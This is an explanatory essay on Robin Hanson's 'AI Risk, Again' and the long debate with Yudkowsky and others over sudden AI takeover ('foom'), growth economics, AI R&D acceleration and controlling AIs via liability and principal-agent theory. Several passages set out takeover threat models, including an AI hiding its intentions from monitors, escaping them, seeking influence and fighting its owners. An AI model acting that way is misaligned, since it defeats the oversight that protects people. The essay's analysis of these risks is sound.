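# Robin Hanson's "AI Risk, Again" (2023) and the argument over sudden AI takeover

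## What is "AI Risk, Again", and whose predictions held up in the debate it continues?

"AI Risk, Again" is a blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published on his site Overcoming Bias on 3 March 2023. Hanson teaches at George Mason University and has written a book about a future economy of simulated brains. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT about three months earlier, and Hanson's Twitter feed was full of people who called AI companies irresponsible for releasing a system they thought might have killed everyone. Many wanted regulation to slow or stop AI until researchers learned to control it. Hanson had answered such worries many times and thought it was time to restate his position.

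Hanson expects AI to transform the economy within the next few centuries, with many competing ventures sharing in the change. He thinks owners will lose some control over their AIs, as shareholders already do to managers, but that competition will keep the losses bearable. The catastrophe his opponents fear requires one small project to outgrow the whole world almost overnight. He grants that this is logically possible but finds it very far from past experience. He thinks slowing AI to guard against it might halt progress altogether, and that it is too early to learn much about controlling systems nobody has built.

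The overnight scenario is called "foom". In it, one AI project grows within weeks or hours from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world. This is a local takeoff, because the growth happens inside a single project. In a global takeoff, AI progress may also be very fast by today's standards, but it spreads across many projects and the whole economy, so no one participant leaves all the others behind. Hanson expects something like a global takeoff. He has also long taken seriously the idea of brain emulations, or "ems", which are scanned human brains run as software. Most AI researchers ignore this route to machine intelligence.

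### The debate of 2008 to 2013

The argument started on the same blog, Overcoming Bias, which Hanson shared in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky then hoped to build a self-improving AI himself, and the institute had asked for donations to do it. The two traded long posts late that year and debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In 2013 MIRI collected the posts, the live debate and some later essays in an ebook of about 700 pages. The exchange has an iconic status among transhumanists comparable to that of the Scopes Trial, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

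In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn reread the ebook of the debate for *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* and found that the two men's positions differ somewhat from the reputation by which many people know them. For instance, Yudkowsky and Hanson hardly disagreed about when machine intelligence would arrive. Both thought it would probably come this century, and neither claimed to know the decade.

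They disagreed about how it would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a local jump in ability "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He thought the resulting AI would be so much smarter than anything else that it could soon produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky reasoned from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributed most of the difference between the species to better algorithms rather than size. By analogy, he thought an AI project might need only about ten deep insights, perhaps only one or two important ones, to go from below human ability to far above it. He did not expect hardware to hold it back, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's.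 Once an AI could rewrite its own code, he argued, each improvement would help it find the next. The gains would mostly stay with that AI, because changing its own source code is much easier than selling the change to a neighbour that runs on different code. The AI projects he saw at conferences had so little in common that he could not imagine them trading anything.

Hanson reasoned from the history of other technologies, in which most tools became useful through thousands of small insights accumulated in a large community of makers and users. He thought the sizes of insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and very few large. He credited human power mainly to "content", meaning the knowledge and practices that societies have accumulated since language began. He thought the rest of us would still outcompete a group of humans who had better brains but were isolated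 in a forest. He also gave little weight to the variety of AI designs, since new technologies usually begin in a confusing range of styles (he mentioned steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail) and then settle on one. After that, he argued, improvements pass easily from maker to maker, and the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy take off together.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had an underlying disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts, mostly from economics, that had already produced successful predictions, because people are bad at telling a real explanation of the past from one fitted to it afterwards. Yudkowsky was willing to build new concepts for what he regarded as a new kind of event.

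*Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an essay on Richard Hanania's website, lists seven of Hanson's main pieces on AI risk from 2009 to 2022. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that it was the wrong time to put much effort into the subject. By June 2022, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he had reduced the matter to the question of why anyone should expect advances in AI to be so much "lumpier" than advances in earlier technologies, meaning that they would come in much bigger jumps.

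### How 1a3orn scored it

For each prediction, 1a3orn asked who would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years, someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky. This is a looser test than scoring probabilistic forecasts, but the two men had given very few probabilities.

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, a project to build a huge database of common knowledge by writing it out by hand as logical statements. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, believed that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found that reasonable and said that, if Lenat was anywhere near right, he would expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought the database held almost no knowledge of the real world. He proposed testing this by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol, and expected that the program could then do very little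 beyond some simple mathematics. Modern language models learn from ordinary text, far surpass Cyc, and don't need its database. Hanson had already acknowledged by 2011 that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong format.

Yudkowsky also did better at predicting which technology would arrive first. Hanson thought ems were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first, but in 2023 ems looked as distant as they had in 2008, while AI was well on its way. 1a3orn counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky because both men had stressed their uncertainty about timing.

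Hanson was closer to right than Yudkowsky about whether AI projects could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky had argued that even two AIs of the same design, if they formed their concepts separately, would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language". The field has since converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. Developers routinely take a network that somebody else trained and adapt it to a new task. Some commenters under the post sided with Yudkowsky on this point. One pointed out that labs mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, and another that merging two networks by averaging their weights requires a common starting point and shared early training, which most large language models lack. That objection seems fair for learned content. It gives much less support to Yudkowsky's parallel claim about methods, because a real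 improvement to the transformer would help with speech, images and text, whoever found it.

1a3orn judged Hanson right about computing power too, and thought this item a little more important than Cyc. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The deep-learning boom began much that way. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, ran on graphics processors, which let its makers train a far bigger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled roughly every six months. One commenter countered that if someone had sent the last decade's research papers back to 2008 without the chips, people would probably have got pretty far on the hardware they had.

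### Algorithms and computing power in 2026

That commenter's point looks stronger now than it did in 2023. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from the same year, offers a compatible guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. All of this is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that algorithms are important.

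But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and here Yudkowsky's picture fares badly. He had joined two claims, that better methods drive progress and that a project can get by on modest hardware. The first has recovered a good deal of ground. The second has not. At a hundred billion operations a second, roughly what a good desktop processor managed in 2008, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about three million years. (Yudkowsky was talking about running a mind and not about training one, and small language models do run on a laptop. They are also much weaker than the large ones.)

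Compute matters to the search for algorithms because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes the work of AIs. If it rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 100^0.55, or about 12.6. If compute also rises a hundredfold, progress speeds up a hundredfold. The exponents are assumptions, and a twelvefold speed-up would still be enormous, but on this model an AI that can multiply only its own thinking speeds up progress much less than one that also has a data centre for experiments.

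Many algorithmic improvements also pay off only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A project with a small machine would gain little from it. Davidson thinks scale dependence is probably only a minor obstacle to AI improving AI software explosively without more hardware. So it hinders a small project in a basement more than it hinders a fast takeoff at a large company.

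"Algorithmic" progress may also not consist of the insights Yudkowsky had in mind. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes only 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a minute fraction of what leading models use, so the ratio may well be different at the frontier. If it holds there, much of the progress comes from collecting text more widely and selecting it better, which sounds more like Hanson's content than a deep insight about architecture.

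### The items nobody could settle

One of the questions 1a3orn left open was how much human content matters to AI. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky took this as a vindication because centuries of Go lore had proved unnecessary. Hanson called it very weak evidence because his view had always allowed narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. GPT-4 is evidence for Hanson's side, since OpenAI trained it on a sizeable share of everything people have written. 1a3orn thought Hanson deserved a fraction of a point if language models turned out to matter more for general intelligence than Go programs. By 2026 they plainly do, though the way they are trained doesn't entirely favor Hanson. Kaplan describes a second stage of training that now uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind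 AlphaGo Zero, to teach models to solve science problems and write code.

1a3orn also could not decide whether AI had advanced through a few big insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which fits Hanson's view. A commenter replied that the transformer was a very simple idea and that the main difference between the two models was a lot more compute. Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for expecting simple designs to generalise widely, saying he had pointed out to Hanson that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the ebook for this argument and did not find it.

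The overall verdict was that Hanson's record looks "a little better", based on a small sample, and that a reader who gave Cyc a lot of weight could judge the two records equal. Given what is known in 2026, his lead looks even smaller, because the compute question no longer favors one side as clearly.

### The people who score it for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky thinks his predictions held up better than Hanson's, as he told Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff. He has even said that the outcome was further from Hanson's position than his own predictions had been, because general systems needed so little architectural complexity. But in the same remark he revised an important part of his view. He had not expected systems to improve so quickly with more compute, and he now thinks they could reach human level or somewhat above without the recursive self-improvement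 he had told Hanson would be necessary.

Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, complained that nobody can check claims of this sort because Yudkowsky had published hardly any forecasts in a form that others could score. Commenters on the post then assessed the debate themselves. Christiano judged that Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson on the 2008 disagreements overall, and was especially critical of Hanson's timelines. Hanson had asked researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability, and had estimated from their answers that reaching it would take about 300 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, had put that field's progress at 5% in twenty years, which at a steady pace means 400 years to reach human ability. In 2022, Christiano tried ten of Mitchell's letter puzzles on an OpenAI model, and it got nine right.

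Yet Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky looked bad on one of the debate's foundations, the idea that a small group could take over the world. He said that AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and that people were mostly arguing about whether a $10 trillion company might grow explosively to the size of the world economy. Oliver Habryka, who works on the forum where this discussion took place, disagreed. He recalled that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2, and argued that teams of ten often beat teams of a thousand. Ten months later another commenter, Zack Davis, counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted that this was evidence against his view.

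Hanson faced similar criticism in the comments under "AI Risk, Again", where a reader pointed him to the pseudonymous writer Gwern's list of his supposed mistakes. Hanson replied that Gwern had not quoted him. He said he did not recall denying that deep learning could scale, or saying that every problem needs its own heavily tailored algorithm. He still expected ems to arrive one day and did not think that prediction had been disproved. When a reader suggested another debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson answered that the invitation was "generally open".

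Jotto999's request for quotations is reasonable, and he is right that ems arriving late would not refute Hanson. But his commenters had already produced two quotations that weaken his case. Davis cited Hanson's prediction that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to use "random human writings". Davis also cited Hanson dismissing as "pure fantasy" the idea that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could yield human-level intelligence. The first prediction has failed outright, and the second looks far worse after 2026 than it did when Hanson made it. Both concern how people would build AI, while Hanson's doubts about foom rest more on the claim that improvements spread, which has held up considerably better.

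## How does the post argue against a sudden takeover by one AI?

Hanson's case against a sudden takeover by one AI starts from economic history. If past trends continue, he writes on Overcoming Bias, the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards, it might double every few months or faster, compared with every 15 years now. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, and that a period of even faster growth might follow within another year or two.

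### Two million years of growth

The forecast goes back to a working paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). Hanson looked for a simple curve to fit estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces, over the last two million years. His preferred curve, in the May 2000 revision, has three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. He added the growth of animal brains as a comparison for the time before there was any economy.

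| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times |

The 6.3 years looks wrong at first, since the economy actually doubles about every 15. The difference comes from the way the model joins an old mode to a new one. If x and y are what the two modes would produce separately, total output is

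(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, the two outputs add up. When a is very large, the total is the bigger of the two, so the new mode takes over abruptly. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at only 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and improved it. A value that low means a very gradual change, and on this model the world is still in the middle of it.

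Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming it would speed growth up by about as much as the earlier ones had. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the earlier speedups of 246 and 144 gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, and using the speedup from brains to hunting gives a little over two weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year.

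The close agreement between these estimates is misleading. They rest on three ratios, one of which starts from the size of animal brains. Hanson's other model, a sum of four exponentials that fits the data almost as well, gives next doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years. The post's "every few months or faster" matches that range better than a figure in weeks. Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, Hanson has put his guess at about a month.

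Hanson also became less specific about the date. In the paper he put the next transition within a century, and in the post he puts it within a few centuries. He had already found a reason for caution about dates when he refitted his models using only data up to 1900. The preferred model got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the main shift to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. As a result, it forecast 22-fold growth for the twentieth century, when the true figure was 37-fold. He concluded that such models are less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

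Hanson gets the decade-long transition from a separate pattern, in which each past transition took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. With a doubling time of 15 years, that suggests ten years or less. He relies on this estimate when he argues that engineers would have plenty of time to notice when an AI misbehaves. But the estimate is for the whole economy speeding up, so someone who expects a single AI to outpace the rest of the economy has no reason to accept it.

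### Doubts about the data and the curve

Nobody measured the output of the Neolithic world. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel reviewed the available data sets and judged most premodern figures "extremely unreliable". One well-known series, from the economist Michael Kremer, seems to take its numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel was testing the theory that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which is not Hanson's theory. But his doubts about the data also apply to Hanson, whose source, Brad De Long, calculated ancient output from population estimates.

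Bad data affect the precision of Hanson's forecast more than its general direction. If farming's true doubling time was about 455 years, half of what he thought, then farming economies grew 492 times as fast as hunting ones, and industry grew 72 times as fast as farming. The next doubling time would then be between about five days and a month, which is still extremely fast.

Hanson's argument would be weakened more if the idea of repeated growth modes were wrong. Garfinkel found the evidence at least as consistent with a single upward step around the Industrial Revolution, and one step is very little to extrapolate from. A commenter under the review preferred continuous acceleration. He complained that three exponentials fit the data since 1500 "terribly", although those data are the best available, and that a model with so many adjustable parameters should fit better than a simple one.

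Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, worked out the continuous version in detail. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it comes down to

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 and the median date at 2047. He doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it might either grow enormously or collapse. There is good reason not to read such curves literally. In 1960 three researchers used one to predict that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

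Roodman and Hanson disagree about the shape of past economic growth, but both of their curves imply much faster growth in the future. Neither curve can settle the argument about foom, because each uses one number for the whole world at each date and so doesn't show whether an acceleration began in one workshop or many.

Hanson also argues from history. He grants that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have come from a single underlying innovation. But even with these innovations, the three biggest in history, large parts of the relevant world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest.

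Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and largely shares Yudkowsky's fears, replied to the post soon after it appeared. He could not see what rule Hanson uses to decide when a trend is relevant. His example was a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York, which would transform the economy in minutes, far faster than any past transition. To judge whether it would kill all of humanity, people would work out the explosion's effects rather than compare its speed with past trends. Shapira suspected that people can only pick the right trend after doing that kind of causal analysis. Hanson answered that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating rates and was only appealing to uncertainty.

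Both complaints seem fair. History can't show that AI belongs in the same category as farming and steam power. But if it doesn't, the people who predict a sudden takeover have to explain what will make AI grow so much faster and in only one place.

### What foom would need

Hanson's other line of attack is to list what the scenario requires. According to the post, all of these would have to be true:

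- One small AI venture stumbles on a single, extremely potent innovation.
- It keeps other ventures from using that innovation while it grows.
- The resulting system becomes far smarter than everyone else in almost all important areas.
- It also manages the enormous internal coordination problems of something so large.
- It is a full agent with plans and goals of its own, and not just a tool.
- Its goals end up very far from its owners', even though it had tested well before the explosion.
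- The usual monitoring fails to notice this or fails to stop it, because the growth is too quick or because the system has hidden its intentions.

The post gives no probabilities. If the seven conditions were independent and each had, for example, a 50% chance, the chance of the whole scenario would be 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. At 90% each, it would be 0.9^7, or about 48%. So a long list of conditions proves little by itself, because the result depends almost entirely on the probabilities someone assigns.

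Shapira (2024), in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, used the 50% version, with a slightly different list, to reconstruct how Hanson gets to a risk below 1%. He called this a known trick, since anyone can make a safe outcome look unlikely by listing everything that has to go right. He also denied that the conditions are independent. He argued that an AI far more intelligent than humanity could easily coordinate its own parts and could build its own economy without waiting for anyone else's. A system that improves a thousandfold and has hostile goals, he added, has probably also escaped its monitors. Hanson replied that Shapira would then have to name the underlying event that makes all these things happen together.

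Shapira's candidate is a huge jump in intelligence inside one system, which does reduce the number of conditions that need separate support. Suppose the jump has a 20% chance, and each of the other six conditions has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have come true. The scenario then has a probability of about 11%, which is far too high to ignore. (These figures are also only illustrative.) The jump would make broad ability and internal coordination much more likely, but we would still know little about the system's goals or whether a rival is a week behind. Hanson also doubts the jump more than any other condition, so Shapira has mainly shifted the argument to whether that first condition holds.

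In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader suggested that self-improving AI is unlike earlier inventions, and that if each round of improvement makes the next one quicker, the first system to start might win without holding anyone back. Hanson answered that all past growth came from the world economy recursively improving itself. The reader thought this was a good point but replied that industry had spread slowly enough for people to learn from it, whereas competitors might have no time to copy an AI that doubled its abilities in minutes or hours.

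Hanson responded that a factory takes a few months to produce goods worth as much as the factory cost, so a few months is the natural doubling time of factories that make factories. The reader then asked what this had to do with AI if most of the gains came from algorithms. This is a good question, because the factory limit applies to an AI that needs more machines but not to one that only needs better code. A better reply would be that the search for better code also needs computing power, though that may not slow the search to the pace of factory building.

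Hanson told another reader that he was not claiming any "natural ceilings" on intelligence. On 7 March 2023 he also added a paragraph to the post about systems like ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Some people had argued that with enough data and hardware these systems would match or surpass humans, including in many kinds of action. Hanson said that even this would not be enough for foom. Even to attempt it, a system would need to be very good at designing and testing alternative architectures for itself, and it might still fail.

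### The 2024 debate

Shapira and Hanson debated for two hours in July 2024. In his announcement, *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own probability of doom at around 50% and Hanson's at under 1%.

Hanson explained more fully than in the post why he expects growth to spread. He said that innovation consists of invention and diffusion, and that diffusion usually matters more. It is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the whole, because it grows mostly by trading and interacting with everyone else. Shapira answered, in an analysis he wrote afterwards, that diffusion inside a single giant AI would take less than a millisecond. This is perhaps his best argument, because it starts from Hanson's own theory. But it is incomplete, because even if an idea spreads instantly through one mind, the AI may still need a laboratory or a factory to find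 out whether it works.

They also disagreed about who would share in the growth. Shapira pointed out that the human economy took off and left other species behind. Even if tigers had noticed the Industrial Revolution, they would have had only a few decades to react, while their genes need hundreds of thousands of years to adapt. Hanson replied that animals were very poor at monitoring threats and coordinating against them, whereas people have institutions for both. He expected an acceleration to show up over something like five years, not a weekend.

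Shapira then weakened his claim about speed, writing that his fears did not require foom at any particular rate and that even years or decades would be fast enough if people could neither align the AI nor keep up with it. This position is easier to defend, but it falls outside the scenario Hanson was attacking. To argue against a slower takeover, Hanson has to rely on competition among AIs and on people's ability to control them.

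The debate also produced a way to check Hanson's view. He measures progress by the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and thought it "not at all crazy" that humans might still be better at some jobs in 2100. If companies began automating tasks much faster and their revenue rose to match, he would consider that a departure from trend and look more closely. Shapira thought it would be too late by then.

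### The evidence of 2026

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

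This is real feedback from AI into AI research, and it is happening inside individual companies, much as Yudkowsky expected, but it is very far from foom. At double speed, a year's progress takes six months. To fit ten years of progress at the old pace into a week, the pace would have to rise about 520-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still finds the report alarming and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He might be right about the direction, but the lower end of METR's range is close to no acceleration. In its more measured *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

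Hanson's second condition concerns whether improvements spread, and his case depends on their doing so. But a leading company is trying to prevent that. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. Companies have always kept trade secrets, and these usually leak or get rediscovered. Still, if research speeds up, a secret that lasts six months will be worth more than it used to be.

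Epoch AI, a research group, came close to testing what Hanson's addendum says foom would need. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human method's gain. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches the same conclusion from two case studies, and warns that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

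These results don't contradict METR's. METR measured how fast people and AIs improve models together, while Epoch tested AIs working alone. AI can evidently speed up much research without yet being good at coming up with the ideas. The agents Epoch tested don't seem to meet Hanson's requirement, although one training method is a small sample and the models keep improving.

The commercial race does not look like one project leaving its rivals behind. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the smaller company was overtaking the larger one. He also mentions fierce price competition from open-source models, which a company with a decisive secret would have little reason to worry about. But sales reflect only released models, and a lead could appear first in models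 that companies keep private.

Hanson's premise that ventures are small compared with the world also still holds for the leading AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in roughly $100 billion a year in the second half of 2026, around a tenth of one percent of the well over $100 trillion the world produces annually.

It may not hold for long. Todd estimated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Growth has slowed since then, but eightfold a year means doubling every four months, and three years at that pace would turn a tenth of one percent of the present world economy into half of it. Hanson wrote in his growth paper that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they run into the size of the economy around them. Very rarely, a sector keeps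 its pace and the whole economy's growth rate rises to match. He expected such a sector to exist on a small scale well before it showed up in the overall figures. AI revenue that doubles every few months is roughly what the start of his next growth mode would look like. It is also one of the two parts of the warning sign he named in 2024. The other is a sharp rise in the rate at which machines take over people's jobs.

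## Can many AIs be kept under control, and was it too early to try harder?

If AI spreads across many companies, as Hanson expects, people will still have to control the AIs that run them. Hanson sees this as a new case of the old problem of controlling the leaders of organisations, who usually take something extra for themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Economists call this extra "rents". When a reader of Overcoming Bias asked about the word, Hanson endorsed another reader's explanation that low rents are a sign that less powerful people can restrain more powerful ones.

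Hanson therefore uses control rents as a rough measure of how badly control fails. He thinks they are higher at nonprofits and publicly traded companies than at private ones, and that people culturally distant from the leaders, such as the poor, usually pay higher rents. But he writes on Overcoming Bias that competition between organisations keeps rents tolerable, even though a large organisation is already a kind of "super-intelligence" compared with a single person.

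AIs may be harder to restrain because humans would be slower, less competent and more culturally distant. Hanson allows for this by supposing that control rents might double or quadruple, but he thinks humans would still have "a rich and growing future". He does not explain how he chose those multiples.

### What a fourfold rise would cost

Some illustrative figures show why Hanson is relaxed about AIs taking a larger share of output than leaders do now. Suppose leaders now take 5%, AIs later take 20%, and the economy doubles every four months. Of each $100 of output, everyone else would get $80 instead of $95. Growth would make up the difference in about a month. After a year, the original $100 of output would have grown to $800, and everyone else would get $640.

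The calculation assumes many small ventures, so an AI that seizes one gets only a small part of the economy. It also assumes that property rights hold, so that the $640 reaches its owners. Even then, most people might own little of it. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023), Hanson divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or things AIs need, such as energy and land, and everyone else. Almost everyone alive belongs to the last group. If AI suddenly came to dominate the economy, he writes, they would lose most of their wealth, including their ability to earn a living, and without enough charity most humans might starve.

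His remedy is "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which individuals or benefactors would buy in advance. It would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets. He prefers it to a basic income funded by local taxes because AI activity might be spread very unevenly around the globe. Without insurance or some other stake in the new economy, a worker could be ruined even if control rents were zero.

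### Law, liability and insurance

The Quillette essay describes the most likely future as "lawful capitalism", in which companies monitor and test their AIs because testing is cheap and they pay when an AI misbehaves. The worst failures Hanson expects resemble military coups or managers stealing from a company's owners, which usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

Hanson's argument doesn't depend on AIs being kind. Most working adults could band together to kill the retired and take their property. Hanson thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment, and because one seizure would make it easier to carry out another, in which they might be the victims. He expects AIs to have similar reasons for caution. But workers also have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, whereas an AI has no prospect of becoming human.

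Where an AI might hurt outsiders more than its owners, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He worked this out for sudden takeovers in *Foom Liability*, another post on Overcoming Bias. For every catastrophe, he reasons, there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If companies faced heavy penalties for near misses, they would guard against the catastrophe too. He proposes strict liability, which already covers people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and under which owners pay however careful they were. The damages would be

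D = (M + H) × F^N.

The owner would owe (H + M) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims. Policymakers would choose M, a sum above zero, and F, a number above one. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, including self-improvement, deliberate deception, negligent monitoring and fighting the owners for control. If H is $10 million, M is $1 million and F is 3, the owner would pay $11 million for an accident with none of these signs and $891 million for one with four.

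Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if it applied worldwide. A forum reply, also titled *Foom Liability*, first took it for a near-total ban on advanced AI, but on reflection preferred it to a pause and called for the most ambitious labs to insure against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, who teaches law, explains a related plan to let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Nobody can sue after human extinction, so both plans work only if near misses come first and somebody notices them.

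### Are smarter agents worse agents?

Shapira objected to the comparison with organisations. He granted that large ones are superintelligent in a sense, but he expects AIs to be far more intelligent. He wrote that we can infer very little about managing something much smarter than any human from people's ability to manage a group of humans.

Hanson had addressed a similar worry in his 2019 Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Paul Christiano. Christiano had described AIs that get ever better at reaching easily measured targets, such as profits or few complaints, while the targets drift away from what people want. He also described some AIs seeking influence for its own sake, until humans lost control. Hanson read this as a claim that agents get worse as they get smarter.

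Economists have written thousands of papers on the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you can't fully watch them. They find that agents are harder to manage when they can hide what they know and do, when results are noisy, when few others could do the job, and when agents can easily coordinate. Hanson knew of no finding that intelligence makes agents harder to manage. The standard models already assume perfectly rational agents, yet those agents typically take only modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer advisers.

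In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched extensively for models that fit the AI case and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The vast majority of models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out Yudkowsky's main fear, an AI that does something its owners never thought of. And rents cover only what the principal loses on the job, so if an agent spends the wages on a gun and later shoots the employer, economists do not count that as a rent.

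Hanson replied that he had only placed the burden of argument on people who think AI is radically different, and that anyone can complain that economic theory rests on unproven assumptions. But the specific complaint here is that economists have hardly studied agents who are much cleverer than their principals, so the lack of a bad result is weak evidence. Another reader searched the five reviews Hanson had cited for models of such agents and found none.

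Hanson's own list of what makes agents hard to manage also weakens his case. Even if intelligence does no harm in itself, an AI can hide more from its owner when it understands its task far better than the owner does, and copies of one AI may coordinate easily. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if monitoring gets harder or tasks get more complex, though they think competition between easily copied AIs might hold rents down. Hanson accepts in Quillette that an AI whose owners can't follow what it does would be freer to pursue its own interests.

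Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too*, pointed out that human agents betray their principals "to the utmost" when they can get away with it. The modest rents in Hanson's models therefore depend on courts or rivals strong enough to punish the agent. Carlier and Davidson thought people would promptly stop using AIs if nobody could enforce contracts with them, but that helps only if people find out early enough.

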